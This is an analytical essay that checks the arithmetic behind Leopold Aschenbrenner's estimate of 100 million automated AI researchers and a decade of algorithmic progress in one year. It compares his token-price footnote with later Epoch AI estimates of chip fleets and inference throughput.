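# How many automated AI researchers, and how fast: the arithmetic behind a decade of AI progress in one year

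## The claim and the terms needed to follow it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so that each improvement speeds up the next. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed every person at intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines, and could therefore design its own successor. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* estimated how many automated researchers the world's AI chips could run by about 2027 and how much they would speed up AI research.

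Until that April, Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on a team that looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. By the time the essays drew attention, he had founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do the intellectual work people do. He writes in the preface that the essays draw on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip", so the figures are not inside data from OpenAI. The news site Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), warned that he relied heavily on speculation and projection. A specialist in AI governance told Fortune (2025) that the essays were "a big achievement" but that the ideas in them were not new. If so, other people shared the thinking behind the calculation.

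### What Aschenbrenner claimed

The second chapter of the series, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, starts from when an AI system can do the whole job of a researcher at a leading AI company. Aschenbrenner describes that job as reading the literature, coming up with questions, writing and running experiments, interpreting the results, and starting again. All of it happens on a computer, so nobody would have to solve robotics or automate a biology laboratory first. Based on simple extrapolation, he thought AI could match or surpass the best people at this job by the end of 2027. The rest of the chapter is conditional on that.

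A company with one such system could run many copies of it. Aschenbrenner expected that by 2027 there would be enough chips to run perhaps 100 million "human-equivalents", and that soon afterwards these would work at ten times human speed or more. By his count, a leading AI company in 2024 had a few hundred researchers and engineers doing the same work. He argued that the larger workforce could make ten years of algorithmic progress in one year or less.

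Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same performance with less computation. Halving the computation needed to reach a given level of skill is equivalent to doubling the number of chips, so people in the field call it a gain in "effective compute". They measure these gains in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, and half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2. Aschenbrenner puts recent algorithmic progress at about half an OOM a year. Ten years at that pace would yield 5 OOMs, a factor of 100,000, and his headline claim is 5 OOMs or more within a year. He likens this to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, OpenAI's language models of 2019 and 2023, which he describes as going from a preschooler to a smart high-schooler.

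The chapter's figures vary more than the headline suggests. In its opening pages, the automated researchers work at ten times human speed or more, but a few paragraphs later there are 100 million of them "each working at 100x human speed". The growth in research effort is "more than 100,000x" in one passage and a million-fold in another. The estimate of a tenfold speed-up in research stays nearly the same throughout, and Aschenbrenner calls it conservative. He also gives a slower schedule, in case the last parts of a researcher's job prove hard to automate. On that schedule, AI makes research 1.5 to 2 times faster in 2026 or 2027, at least three times faster one year later, and at least ten times faster only in 2028 or 2029.

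By late 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had investigated how much AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had probably crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic sets that threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. In November 2026, Aschenbrenner told investors in his hedge fund that 2027 could bring three years of progress in twelve months, according to Mint's *From Nvidia to gold*. *AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the fund modelled a range of two to six years and estimated the current pace at 1.5 to 2 times the old one.

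Those numbers are close to the slower schedule of 2024 and well short of tenfold. They do not refute the larger claim, because that claim concerns the time after full automation, and because the letter covers AI progress overall while the chapter counts only algorithmic progress. The letter is not independent confirmation of the chapter either, since the same man wrote both. He also has money at stake. Hindustan Times reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* that Anthropic is among his fund's largest holdings and that he is married to the chief of staff of Anthropic's chief executive.

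### Tokens, copies and human-equivalents

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token is a short word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark, and averages about three quarters of an English word. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Running the trained model is called inference.

To write text, the chips pass everything written so far through the weights and compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the end, and the chips repeat the process with the longer text. An answer of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand rounds, and in the basic procedure each round can begin only after the previous one has ended.

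A language model does research by reading and writing tokens. To "think" about a problem, it writes out its reasoning before its answer. To run an experiment, it writes a program, other software executes the program, and the results come back as text for the model to read. People can therefore try to count artificial researchers by counting tokens, though a token count measures only the amount of work, not its quality.

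Since the weights stay the same during use, one set of them can serve many texts at once. A company loads the weights onto a group of chips, and that group advances dozens or hundreds of texts at the same time, each with its own task and history. Each of these running instances is a copy. Other groups of chips hold the same weights and run more copies, and all the chips together are the fleet. An additional copy needs only a share of the chips' time, with no further training, and it disappears when the operator gives that share to something else. Aschenbrenner sees this as a large advantage over hiring, because a company could teach one automated researcher how its code and projects work and then copy it, while 100 million new employees would each need training.

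A human-equivalent is the amount of AI output that matches one person working at normal speed. Much confusion comes from mixing it up with a copy. A copy that works five times as fast as a person counts as five human-equivalents, so 100 million human-equivalents could be 100 million copies at human speed or 20 million copies at five times human speed (own arithmetic). The unit is a rate, so the total work also depends on how long the AI runs. One human-equivalent running day and night works 168 hours a week, a little over four 40-hour working weeks (own arithmetic).

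Aschenbrenner defines "normal speed" by assuming that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, and suggests that readers consider their own internal monologue. He calls this a rough estimate, accurate to an order of magnitude.

### Throughput and serial speed

Throughput is the number of tokens per second that a chip or a fleet produces across all copies. Serial speed is the number of tokens per second that one copy produces, one after another. A fleet can have high throughput even when every copy in it is slow.

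Ten copies that each write 100 tokens a minute, Aschenbrenner's figure for human speed, have the same throughput as one copy that writes 1,000, so both count as ten human-equivalents. If the job is to read ten unrelated papers that would each take a person an hour, the ten slow copies can read one paper each and finish in an hour. The fast copy reads the papers one after another, at six minutes each, and also finishes in an hour.

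Now suppose the job is to repair a program with ten faults, where each fault can be seen only after the previous one is repaired, and each repair takes a person an hour. The fast copy needs one hour. The ten slow copies need ten hours, because only one of them can make a repair at a time, while the other nine can only guess at faults that nobody can see yet. The fast copy can always do the work of the ten slow ones by taking their jobs in turn, provided it can keep track of them all, but the slow copies can't match its speed when each step depends on the one before. Many steps in research do, because the result of one experiment decides which experiment to run next.

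Experiments also take time, which a faster researcher does not shorten. If every repair in the example needs a one-hour test run, the fast copy finishes after eleven hours, one spent thinking and ten waiting, while a copy at human speed finishes after twenty. The tenfold advantage in speed shrinks to less than twofold (own arithmetic). Aschenbrenner raises a version of this problem in the chapter, and he considers the shortage of computing power for experiments probably the most important obstacle to his conclusion.

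The operator of a fleet can, to some extent, trade throughput for serial speed. A group of chips that works on more texts at once produces more tokens in total, but each text advances more slowly. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner describes two ways to get faster researchers. In the first, the company accepts some loss of efficiency and runs "only" 1 million copies, which raises their speed from about five times human speed to about 100 times. In the second, the automated researchers find methods that make the model itself run 10 or 100 times faster, which he expects to be the first thing they do. As a precedent, he points to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model released a year after the original GPT-4 that ran about ten times as fast, with similar scores on tests of reasoning.

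The two routes lead to very different totals. One million copies at 100 times human speed are still 100 million human-equivalents, the total from the chip estimate. A few lines later, the chapter reaches 100 million researchers *each* at 100 times human speed, which would be 10 billion human-equivalents (own arithmetic). That larger total requires the inventions to arrive first.

### From chips to faster research

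Between the chips and the decade of progress lie five quantities, and each takes up the result of the ones before it.

The arithmetic starts with the number of chips. Because chips differ in power, Aschenbrenner counts them in A100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an A100, a chip Nvidia released in 2020. He expects tens of millions of A100-equivalents by 2027. This number determines how many automated researchers could run at once, but they can't use all the chips, because some must run experiments and train new models.

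The next quantity is the number of tokens each chip produces in an hour. It depends on the model as well as the chip, because a larger model needs more computation per token. Aschenbrenner infers it from the price customers paid for tokens in 2024, and he assumes that the cost per token of the best models stays in the same range as the models improve. Multiplying this number by the number of chips gives the throughput of the fleet.

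Tokens per human-hour then turn throughput into people. This is the number of tokens an AI needs in order to do what a person does in one hour, and 100 tokens a minute make it 6,000. The headcount follows from a single line:

human-equivalents = chips × tokens per chip per hour ÷ tokens per human-hour

An error in any of these three quantities changes the headcount by the same factor. If a chip produces a tenth of the expected tokens, there are a tenth as many researchers, and the same is true if an hour of research takes 60,000 tokens instead of the 6,000 Aschenbrenner assumed. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, so an accurate total is little evidence that each estimate is accurate. Anyone with the right access could count the chips and measure the tokens they produce, but the number of tokens in an hour of research depends on what counts as an hour of research, and an internal monologue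 is a weak basis for estimating it.

Serial speed doesn't change the headcount, but it determines how many copies the total is divided into and therefore how long a chain of dependent steps takes. This matters a lot for the claim about a single year, because a hundred million researchers working at human speed would still have only twelve months in total for steps that each depend on the result of the last.

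The last term is the gain from added researchers, which converts research effort (the total labour put into research, in human-equivalents) into a pace of progress. Doubling the number of researchers rarely doubles the work done. *Situational Awareness Summarized—Part 2*, a reader's summary of the chapter, doubts that so many copies would be as effective as they sound, because they would have to communicate and correct errors, and would repeat each other's work. It compares this to Brooks's law, the rule of thumb that adding people to a late software project makes it later. It also calls a decade of progress in a year "an oddly specific prediction" and asks why so many fast researchers should not achieve a century's progress, or a millennium's.

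Aschenbrenner would probably answer both doubts by pointing to his own discount. He supposes that a million times more research effort makes progress only ten times faster, so he already concedes that nearly all the added labour is wasted or held up waiting for computing power. With so steep a discount, his conclusion might still stand even if the headcount were wrong by a wide margin, and he does write that the exact numbers "don't matter that much", beyond showing that the idea is plausible. Whether that is justified depends on how much added researchers speed up progress at scales no human research effort has come near.

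## The calculation that yields 100 million researchers

The figure of 100 million comes from a footnote of about a hundred words in Situational Awareness. Automated researchers did not exist in 2024, so nobody could measure how many tokens a chip produces while running one. Aschenbrenner instead estimated the tokens per chip from the hourly cost of running a chip and the price per token of an existing model.

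### The footnote step by step

1. By 2027 there are tens of millions of A100-equivalents, and each costs about $1 an hour to run.
2. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, costs about $0.03 per 1,000 tokens, so a dollar buys about 33,000 tokens.
3. Tens of millions of chips, times $1 an hour, times 33,000 tokens per dollar, make about one trillion tokens an hour.
4. A person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, which is 6,000 an hour.
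5. One trillion divided by 6,000 is about 200 million human-equivalents, running day and night.
6. If half the chips do experiments instead, 100 million human-equivalents remain.

*Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a later chapter of Situational Awareness, also uses the first step's price of $1 an hour, this time to estimate the cost of the cluster (a large group of linked chips) that trained GPT-4. Aschenbrenner puts the cluster at about 25,000 A100s, which at $1 an hour each for two to three years cost roughly $500 million. He gets the same total from about 10,000 H100-equivalents at $25,000 each, with the chips making up half the cost of the cluster. The H100 is Nvidia's successor to the A100, and he counts one as two to three A100s. His $1 an hour therefore covers the chip, building, power and networking, but no profit.

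The $0.03 is a list price. OpenAI's *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023) lists GPT-4 Turbo at $0.01 per 1,000 input tokens (the text a customer sends to the model) and $0.03 per 1,000 output tokens (the text the model writes). Aschenbrenner uses only the output price.

### The effect of rounding

The footnote gives the number of chips only as "tens of millions", which could mean 20 million or 90 million. Its third step uses a trillion tokens an hour, which would take about 30 million chips at 33,000 tokens per chip-hour. One trillion divided by 6,000 is 167 million, not 200 million, and half of that is 83 million. Reaching 100 million after the halving would take 36 million chips. The table gives the result for other fleet sizes, with every other input as in the footnote (own arithmetic).

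| A100-equivalents | Tokens per hour | Human-equivalents, all chips | Human-equivalents, half the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.33 trillion | 56 million | 28 million |
| 20 million | 0.67 trillion | 111 million | 56 million |
| 30 million | 1 trillion | 167 million | 83 million |
| 36 million | 1.2 trillion | 200 million | 100 million |
| 90 million | 3 trillion | 500 million | 250 million |

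Rounding 83 million up to 100 million makes little difference in an estimate this rough, but the choice of 30 million chips matters more. In the main text, Aschenbrenner expects the largest training clusters alone to have "10 million+" A100-equivalents by 2027. Using 10 million in the footnote's calculation would give 28 million researchers.

It is also unclear whether these chips belong to one company or the whole industry. Situational Awareness projects worldwide shipments of 5 to 10 million H100-equivalents in 2024 and tens of millions in 2026. At two to three A100s each, the 2024 shipments alone come to between 10 and 30 million A100-equivalents, so 30 million would be a very low worldwide total for 2027. It would be very high for a single company, since 30 million chips at $1 an hour cost about $260 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the $1 trillion that Situational Awareness projects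 for worldwide AI investment in 2027 (own arithmetic). The distinction matters because Situational Awareness compares the result with the few hundred researchers at one leading AI company. No company could use the whole industry's chips for its own research, and a company with 30 million of its own would need a very large share of the world's spending.

### The calculation as one formula

Written out in full, the footnote has five inputs:

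human-equivalents = (chips × cost per chip-hour × share of chips running researchers) ÷ (price per token × tokens per human-hour)

With the footnote's numbers, and 30 million chips, this gives

(30,000,000 × $1 × 0.5) ÷ ($0.00003 × 6,000) = $15,000,000 ÷ $0.18 ≈ 83 million

In effect, the footnote calculates how many automated researchers a company can run by dividing a chip budget of $15 million an hour by the hourly cost of one researcher. That cost is 18 cents, the price of 6,000 tokens from GPT-4 Turbo.

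As in the shorter formula, a tenfold error in any one input changes the headcount tenfold, and errors in several inputs compound. If the number of chips, the token price, the share of chips and the tokens per human-hour are each uncertain by half an order of magnitude, and the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is about one order of magnitude. That puts the headcount between 8 million and 800 million (own arithmetic). The number of tokens per human-hour is probably uncertain by more than half an order of magnitude.

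The formula's 33,000 tokens per hour works out to about 9 tokens a second for one A100-equivalent, and between 19 and 28 for an H100, counted as two to three A100s (own arithmetic). Engineers can measure this speed directly, so it is the easiest part of the footnote to check. Nine tokens a second is about five and a half times the 100 tokens a minute that Aschenbrenner assumes for a person, so each A100-equivalent counts as five or six people.

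### What a token price measures

The second step works only if the price of a token equals the cost of the chip time that produced it. If OpenAI charged twice that cost, each chip produced twice as many tokens as the footnote implies, and the headcount doubles. A price normally also covers staff, model training and some profit, which would make the footnote's figure too low. But a company competing for customers may sell below cost, which would make the figure too high.

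The result also depends on the price used. OpenAI's announcement lists the older GPT-4 at $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens, and a version that could handle longer texts at $0.12. Those prices reduce the headcount to 42 million and 21 million, respectively. Aschenbrenner also mentions that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro outperformed the original GPT-4 while costing roughly a tenth as much. If that held for output tokens, the headcount would be about 420 million (own arithmetic). Several prices were defensible in mid-2024, and the highest and lowest give headcounts that differ by a factor of twenty, with GPT-4 Turbo somewhere in between.

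A harder problem is that Aschenbrenner's calculation includes only the tokens a model writes, but a model doing research also has to read papers, programs and the results of its experiments, and reread its own earlier work as it goes on. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, models this in *Is a compute crunch coming*. It assumes 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens in general use, and either 25,000 or 128,000 for agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves.

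At GPT-4 Turbo's prices, 1,000 output tokens cost 3 cents. Adding 8,000 input tokens raises the cost to 11 cents, 25,000 to 28 cents, and 128,000 to $1.31. If the 6,000 tokens in a human-hour are all output, these input sizes reduce the 83 million researchers to about 23 million, 9 million and 2 million respectively (own arithmetic). These reductions are upper limits because an operator can store the results of earlier reading, so that the chips need not process the same text again. Also, if the 6,000 tokens include reading, as some of a person's thinking hour surely does, then the average token is cheaper than Aschenbrenner assumed and the headcount goes up. It is unclear from the footnote whether he included reading, since an internal monologue has no input tokens.

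In the footnote, Aschenbrenner counts every chip as working every hour of the year. In practice, chips wait for data, break down, or have no work at night when customers are asleep. The token price already accounts for part of this idle time, because a company has to recover the cost of idle chips from the tokens it sells. So he is in effect assuming that a research fleet would be about as busy as OpenAI's fleet was when it set its prices. That seems reasonable, and perhaps even cautious, since an operator can give automated researchers work at any hour.

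### Why the price would stay flat

The footnote uses 2027 chips but a price from November 2023. An AI able to replace a researcher would presumably be a much larger model than GPT-4 Turbo, and so cost more to run. Aschenbrenner gives two reasons in another footnote to think the price would not rise.

By 2024, GPT-4 cost less to use than GPT-3 had at its release, although it was far more capable.

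The other uses the Chinchilla scaling laws, a 2022 result about how best to divide training computation between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Training computation is proportional to the product of the two, and the result says that they should grow at the same rate. With a hundred times more computation, the model should therefore be ten times larger and trained on ten times more text. The computation needed to produce a token grows with the size of the model, so it would also rise tenfold. In orders of magnitude, the computation per token rises half as fast as the training computation.

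Aschenbrenner applies this to effective compute, and thinks algorithms supply about half of its growth. A hundredfold increase in effective compute then combines a factor of ten from more hardware with a factor of ten from better algorithms. The larger model would cost ten times as much to run, but if the better algorithms also make it ten times cheaper to run, the cost stays the same.

He concedes that gains in training "often, but not always" carry over to running the model, and that some other improvements help only with running it. At his pace of half an order of magnitude a year, if only half of the algorithmic gains carried over and nothing else made up the difference, the cost per token would rise by a quarter of an order of magnitude a year, or nearly sixfold from 2024 to 2027. The 83 million would then become about 15 million (own arithmetic). Still, the flat price has held up reasonably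 well so far. A comment under the forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* lists Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at $25 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo cost $30 per million ($0.03 per 1,000).

The footnote's formula divides the cost of a chip-hour by the price of a token, so a flat token price in dollars is not quite enough to support its result. Aschenbrenner keeps both at their 2023–24 levels, but Situational Awareness expects computing power to get cheaper and mentions a gain of about 35% a year in computation per dollar. Over three years, that makes an A100-equivalent about 2.5 times cheaper, at around 41 cents an hour. If the price of a token stays the same in dollars, it buys 2.5 times as much computation, so each A100-equivalent produces about 40% as many tokens. The headcount drops to about 34 million (own arithmetic).

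Aschenbrenner could reply that his argument from the scaling laws is about computation per token, not dollars. If computation per token stays flat, token prices should fall as chips get cheaper, and the original figure of 83 million is right. But then flat token prices support him less than they seem to, because if chips are getting cheaper, a flat price suggests that each token takes more computation.

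### What a token is worth, and who is working

By setting 6,000 tokens equal to an hour of human thought, Aschenbrenner assumes that a token from the AI is worth as much as a token of a researcher's inner speech. His footnote on prices acknowledges that future models will use more tokens to reason before they answer, and says that pricing a human-equivalent at 100 tokens a minute already accounts for this. That is true only if 100 tokens a minute is enough to cover the extra reasoning. A model that tries ten approaches and discards nine uses ten times the tokens for the same result, and the footnote doesn't adjust for that.

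Some early evidence suggests that the allowance is too small. The same comment under *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* reports that Anthropic spent about $22 per hour of running an automated researcher in one of its experiments, which the commenter converts to at most about a million tokens. The footnote's researcher costs 18 cents an hour. The two figures are not directly comparable, because an AI may do more or less than an hour of human work in an hour of running, but the first is more than 100 times the second.

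The last assumptions are about how the company uses its fleet. The copies run day and night, so each works about four times as many hours as a person on a 40-hour week, and the headcount understates the fleet's labor by that factor. A copy needs almost no chip time while it waits for an experiment to finish, so the company can run another copy in the meantime if there is enough useful work.

The footnote also divides the whole fleet between experiments and automated researchers, which leaves no chips to serve paying customers. Aschenbrenner expects most chips to run models rather than train them, and cites Meta, which had only about 45,000 of its 350,000 H100s in its largest training clusters. But Meta's other chips were there to serve its users. If experiments, customers and automated researchers each took a third of the fleet, the headcount would be 56 million instead of 83 million (own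 arithmetic). A company that believed it was close to superintelligence might well cut off its customers, and in that case the original division stands.

### An internet's worth of tokens every day

One trillion tokens an hour is 24 trillion a day. Aschenbrenner compares this with the roughly 30 trillion tokens in a public, deduplicated copy of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. He writes that the 2027 fleet could generate "an entire internet's worth of tokens, every single day".

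The 30 trillion figure matches the filtered size of a dataset described in Together AI's *RedPajama-Data-v2* (2023). Together AI, which builds tools for open AI models, compiled the dataset from 84 snapshots of Common Crawl in five languages, and the text came to more than 100 trillion tokens before filtering. The daily output would therefore be about 80% of the filtered collection and less than a quarter of the raw one (own arithmetic). Calling the collection "an entire internet" overstates its coverage, since it leaves out most languages and everything that Common Crawl did not reach.

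This comparison doesn't confirm the headcount, because the figure of a trillion tokens an hour is calculated from the same chips and the same price. If the price is a poor guide to what chips can produce, both figures are wrong by the same factor. But the comparison avoids the weakest input, the estimate that an hour of human thought amounts to 6,000 tokens. A reader who rejects that estimate can still accept that the fleet would produce an extraordinary amount of text.

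Aschenbrenner follows the calculation with a remark that the exact numbers matter little "beyond a simple plausibility demonstration". He is right about the claim that automated researchers would far outnumber human ones. If an hour of research took a million tokens instead of 6,000, the headcount would fall from 83 million to 500,000, which is still more than 1,600 times a staff of 300 (own arithmetic). But his argument that research would go ten times faster starts from "a million times more research effort", and with 500,000 researchers the increase would be about 600 times smaller.

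## How many tokens the chips can produce

The footnote's two hardware inputs are the number of chips and the number of tokens each chip produces per hour. In 2024, Aschenbrenner had to project the number of chips and infer the token rate from a price. Epoch AI has since estimated both from company disclosures, chip specifications and speed tests.

### The size of the fleets

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit calculations per second by an H100's (8-bit arithmetic is a low-precision kind common in AI). In its production data, Epoch converts 147,645 A100s into 46,554 H100-equivalents, so one H100 counts as about 3.2 A100s. At Aschenbrenner's rate of two to three A100s per H100, the A100 figures below would be 5 to 37% lower. Both rates compare speeds on paper, and Epoch warns that real performance can differ.

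OpenAI is the only leading AI company to have published its computing capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates how many chips that power could run from the mix of chips Nvidia sold each year and the power each type draws once installed, as described in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives an estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. An older Epoch AI estimate, based on press reports, was 1.1 million. The two are compatible, because OpenAI's fleet more than quadrupled during 2025 and at that pace would have passed 1.1 million around September (own arithmetic).

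| Fleet | Date | H100-equivalents | A100-equivalents (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | end of 2024 | 0.39 million | 1.2 million |
| SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) | end of 2025 | 0.62 million | 2.0 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | end of 2025 | 1.0 million | 3.2 million |
| Anthropic | end of 2025 | 1.19 million | 3.8 million |
| Google DeepMind | end of 2025 | 1.58 million | 5.0 million |
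| OpenAI | end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 5.5 million |
| World, chips in operation | end of 2025 | 16 million | 51 million |
| World, chips in operation | March 2026 | 20.2 million | 64 million |

The world total for 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, and Epoch assumes that a chip starts running about three months after it is sold. If the delay is six months, only 12 million were running. The March 2026 figure comes from Epoch's *Largest AI Data Center*.

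"Tens of millions of A100-equivalents by 2027" was too low as a count of the world's chips. The world passed 50 million a year early, and the stock tripled during 2025. If it tripled again in 2026, it would reach about 190 million by the end of the year (own arithmetic). According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, in the third quarter of 2026. That is 6.3 million A100-equivalents, more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the start of the year (own arithmetic).

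The estimate looks about right as a count of one company's chips. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. It expects this to provide roughly four times as much computing power as a year before, since newer chips do more per watt. For OpenAI that would be about 7 million H100-equivalents, or 22 million A100-equivalents. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts, which Epoch illustrates with 12. Even with 2025 chips, 12 gigawatts could run about 35 million A100-equivalents (own arithmetic), so a single company could have the footnote's 30 million by late 2027.

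That seemed implausible at $1 per chip-hour, which put the bill at about $260 billion a year. But computing has become cheaper. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on it in 2026, and if its fleet grew from 5.5 to 22 million A100-equivalents over the year, each one cost about 48 cents an hour. At that rate, 30 million A100-equivalents cost about $125 billion a year (own arithmetic), two and a half times OpenAI's 2026 budget, which was already triple its 2025 budget. Epoch also reports that chip rental prices rose about 30% in 2026 because supply was tight, so the fall in cost may not continue.

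Aschenbrenner separately guessed that training clusters would reach 10 million A100-equivalents by 2027. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record was 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and at that pace it would reach 10 million A100-equivalents in the summer of 2027 (own arithmetic). A figure from a weaker source fits this trend. Heffernan (2026), in *SpaceX*, relays a September 2026 post in which Musk said that Colossus 2, his company's newer data center in Memphis, held 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Epoch's totals imply that each Blackwell chip is worth about 2.4 H100s, so Colossus 2 would have had around 4 million A100-equivalents (own arithmetic).

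### How much of a fleet could go to research

Epoch estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing power to serve customers and the other half for research and development. An older estimate put the customers' share at 44%. Research and development includes training new models, but in 2024 most of the computing power for it went to experiments rather than final training runs.

If OpenAI kept using the same share of its fleet to serve customers as in 2025, and split the remaining half equally between automated researchers and other research uses, the automated researchers would get a quarter of the fleet, whereas Aschenbrenner gives them half. A quarter of 22 million A100-equivalents is 5.5 million, which could run about 31 million human-equivalents at the footnote's rates (own arithmetic).

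An AI company that cut off its customers to free chips for research might not be able to keep those chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies. Four of those companies (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle) and Meta together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The rent is due every month, and customers supply much of the money. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Without that income, the company could keep its chips only as long as investors were willing to pay for them. They might be, if they believed superintelligence was a year away, but then the size of the research fleet would depend on investors' beliefs as well as on the number of chips.

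Google is in a different position because it owns its chips. Epoch estimates that Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, around three times what Google DeepMind used. The rest served cloud customers and products such as recommendation systems. If Google's managers decided that automated research mattered more, they could give DeepMind many more chips without renting any, but Google would break contracts and earn less.

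Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens grows about 3.4 times a year, while several rough indicators of demand have grown about tenfold. As that gap widens, any company that moves a chip from customers to automated research gives up more in sales. However, Anthropic has lowered customers' limits at busy hours and rewarded them for using its models at other times, which suggests that some of its chips are free when demand is low. Automated researchers could use those chips at little extra cost.

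### How a chip produces tokens

Epoch estimated token production by calculating how fast Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, would run on the 3.4 million Blackwell chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. These chips make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch assumes that the chips all work in racks of 72, with each rack running as one machine.

A chip has processors that do the arithmetic and a fast memory that holds the model's weights. In each round of work, the weights must move from the memory to the processors. This transfer can overlap with the arithmetic, so Epoch counts only the time of the slower one as the duration of the round. A job is compute-bound if the arithmetic is slower and bandwidth-bound if the transfer is slower.

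Reading the input, called prefill, is compute-bound. The chips process all input tokens together, so they need to load the weights only once. For each token, they calculate numbers needed to process later tokens and store them in the KV cache. Without this cache, the chips would have to process the whole text again for every new token. A rack needs about one millisecond of arithmetic to read an 8,000-token input.

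Decode, the stage that writes the output, is usually limited by memory bandwidth because the chips have to load the weights again for every new token. Kimi K2.6 has one trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. A rack can move 576 terabytes a second, so loading them once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, loading takes 868 milliseconds in total, and the processors are mostly idle during that time.

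This is why operators handle many texts at once, which they call batching. The chips load the weights once per round no matter how many texts are waiting for their next token. With 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, each added text costs only about 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic and half a millisecond of traffic. Operators also use the idle processors during writing to read the next batch of requests. For a batch of B texts, the total time is then roughly

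time = the larger of (1.5 × B) and (869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds

A single text takes 870 milliseconds, so the rack produces about 1,150 tokens a second. With 100 texts, the time rises only to 919 milliseconds, and output rises to about 109,000 tokens a second. At 869 texts the two terms are equal, and output peaks at about 667,000 tokens a second (own calculation). Beyond that point arithmetic is the limit, and a larger batch slows each text without increasing total output.

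Speculative decoding also reduces the time chips spend waiting for memory. A small model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the guesses in one round. If the guesses are right, the chips load the weights only once for several tokens. Epoch estimates that this increases total throughput by 1.6 to 2 times, but it helps only while moving data from memory takes longer than the computation.

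Real racks fall short of these figures. Epoch compared its idealized calculation with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which seems to have the same design as K2.6. The runs came from InferenceX, a public collection of speed tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The calculation overestimated the measured speeds by a factor of five on average, though by less at high throughput. It fit the tests best when adjusted to assume that processors reach 65% of their rated speed, memory reaches only 30%, and each round takes an extra 5 milliseconds. These corrections lower the estimated output of one rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. The lower figure is still an extrapolation, because the largest tests used far fewer chips than a full rack.

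### Why the length of the text matters so much

Epoch ran the calculation for three kinds of request, each with 1,000 tokens of output. The table gives its results for all Blackwell chips combined. The last two columns convert these results, assuming the chips amount to 8 million H100-equivalents (40% of 20 million), or about 25 million A100-equivalents (own arithmetic).

| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second, all Blackwell chips | Per A100-equivalent | Compared with the footnote's 9 |
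|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | about 790 | 85 times |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | about 240 | 25 times |
| 128,000 | 500 million | about 20 | 2 times |

The chips and the model are the same in each row, so the fortyfold difference between the first and last rows comes from the length of the input. A request with 128,000 tokens has sixteen times as much to read as one with 8,000, for an answer of the same length. This alone would require up to sixteen times as much computation per output token. But part of the arithmetic, called attention, compares each token with the tokens before it, so its work grows with the square of the length and increases 256 times. The total increase lies between these two numbers. The chips also write more slowly, because they have to load the text's KV cache for every new token, and the cache grows with the text.

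Epoch's explanation of the limit for long texts is not entirely consistent. By its formulas, a longer input makes a job compute-bound sooner. At 25,000 tokens, 130 texts are enough to keep the processors busy, compared with 869 at 8,000 tokens. But the article later describes long requests as more dependent on memory traffic. The formulas assume perfect hardware, so the low memory efficiency in the test runs may explain the discrepancy.

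The estimate for 128,000 tokens is probably too pessimistic for an agent that works on one task for hours. Epoch treats each request as a single exchange, in which the chips read the entire input. An agent that adds a little text at each step can keep most of its KV cache, so the chips read only the new text. They still have to load the whole cache for each token they write, so a long history still slows them down.

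Aschenbrenner's trillion tokens an hour is about 280 million a second (own arithmetic). Epoch's lowest figure, for chips already sold by the end of 2025, is almost twice that, so he underestimated what the world's chips could produce by 2027. He may also have underestimated the output of each chip, depending on the model it runs.

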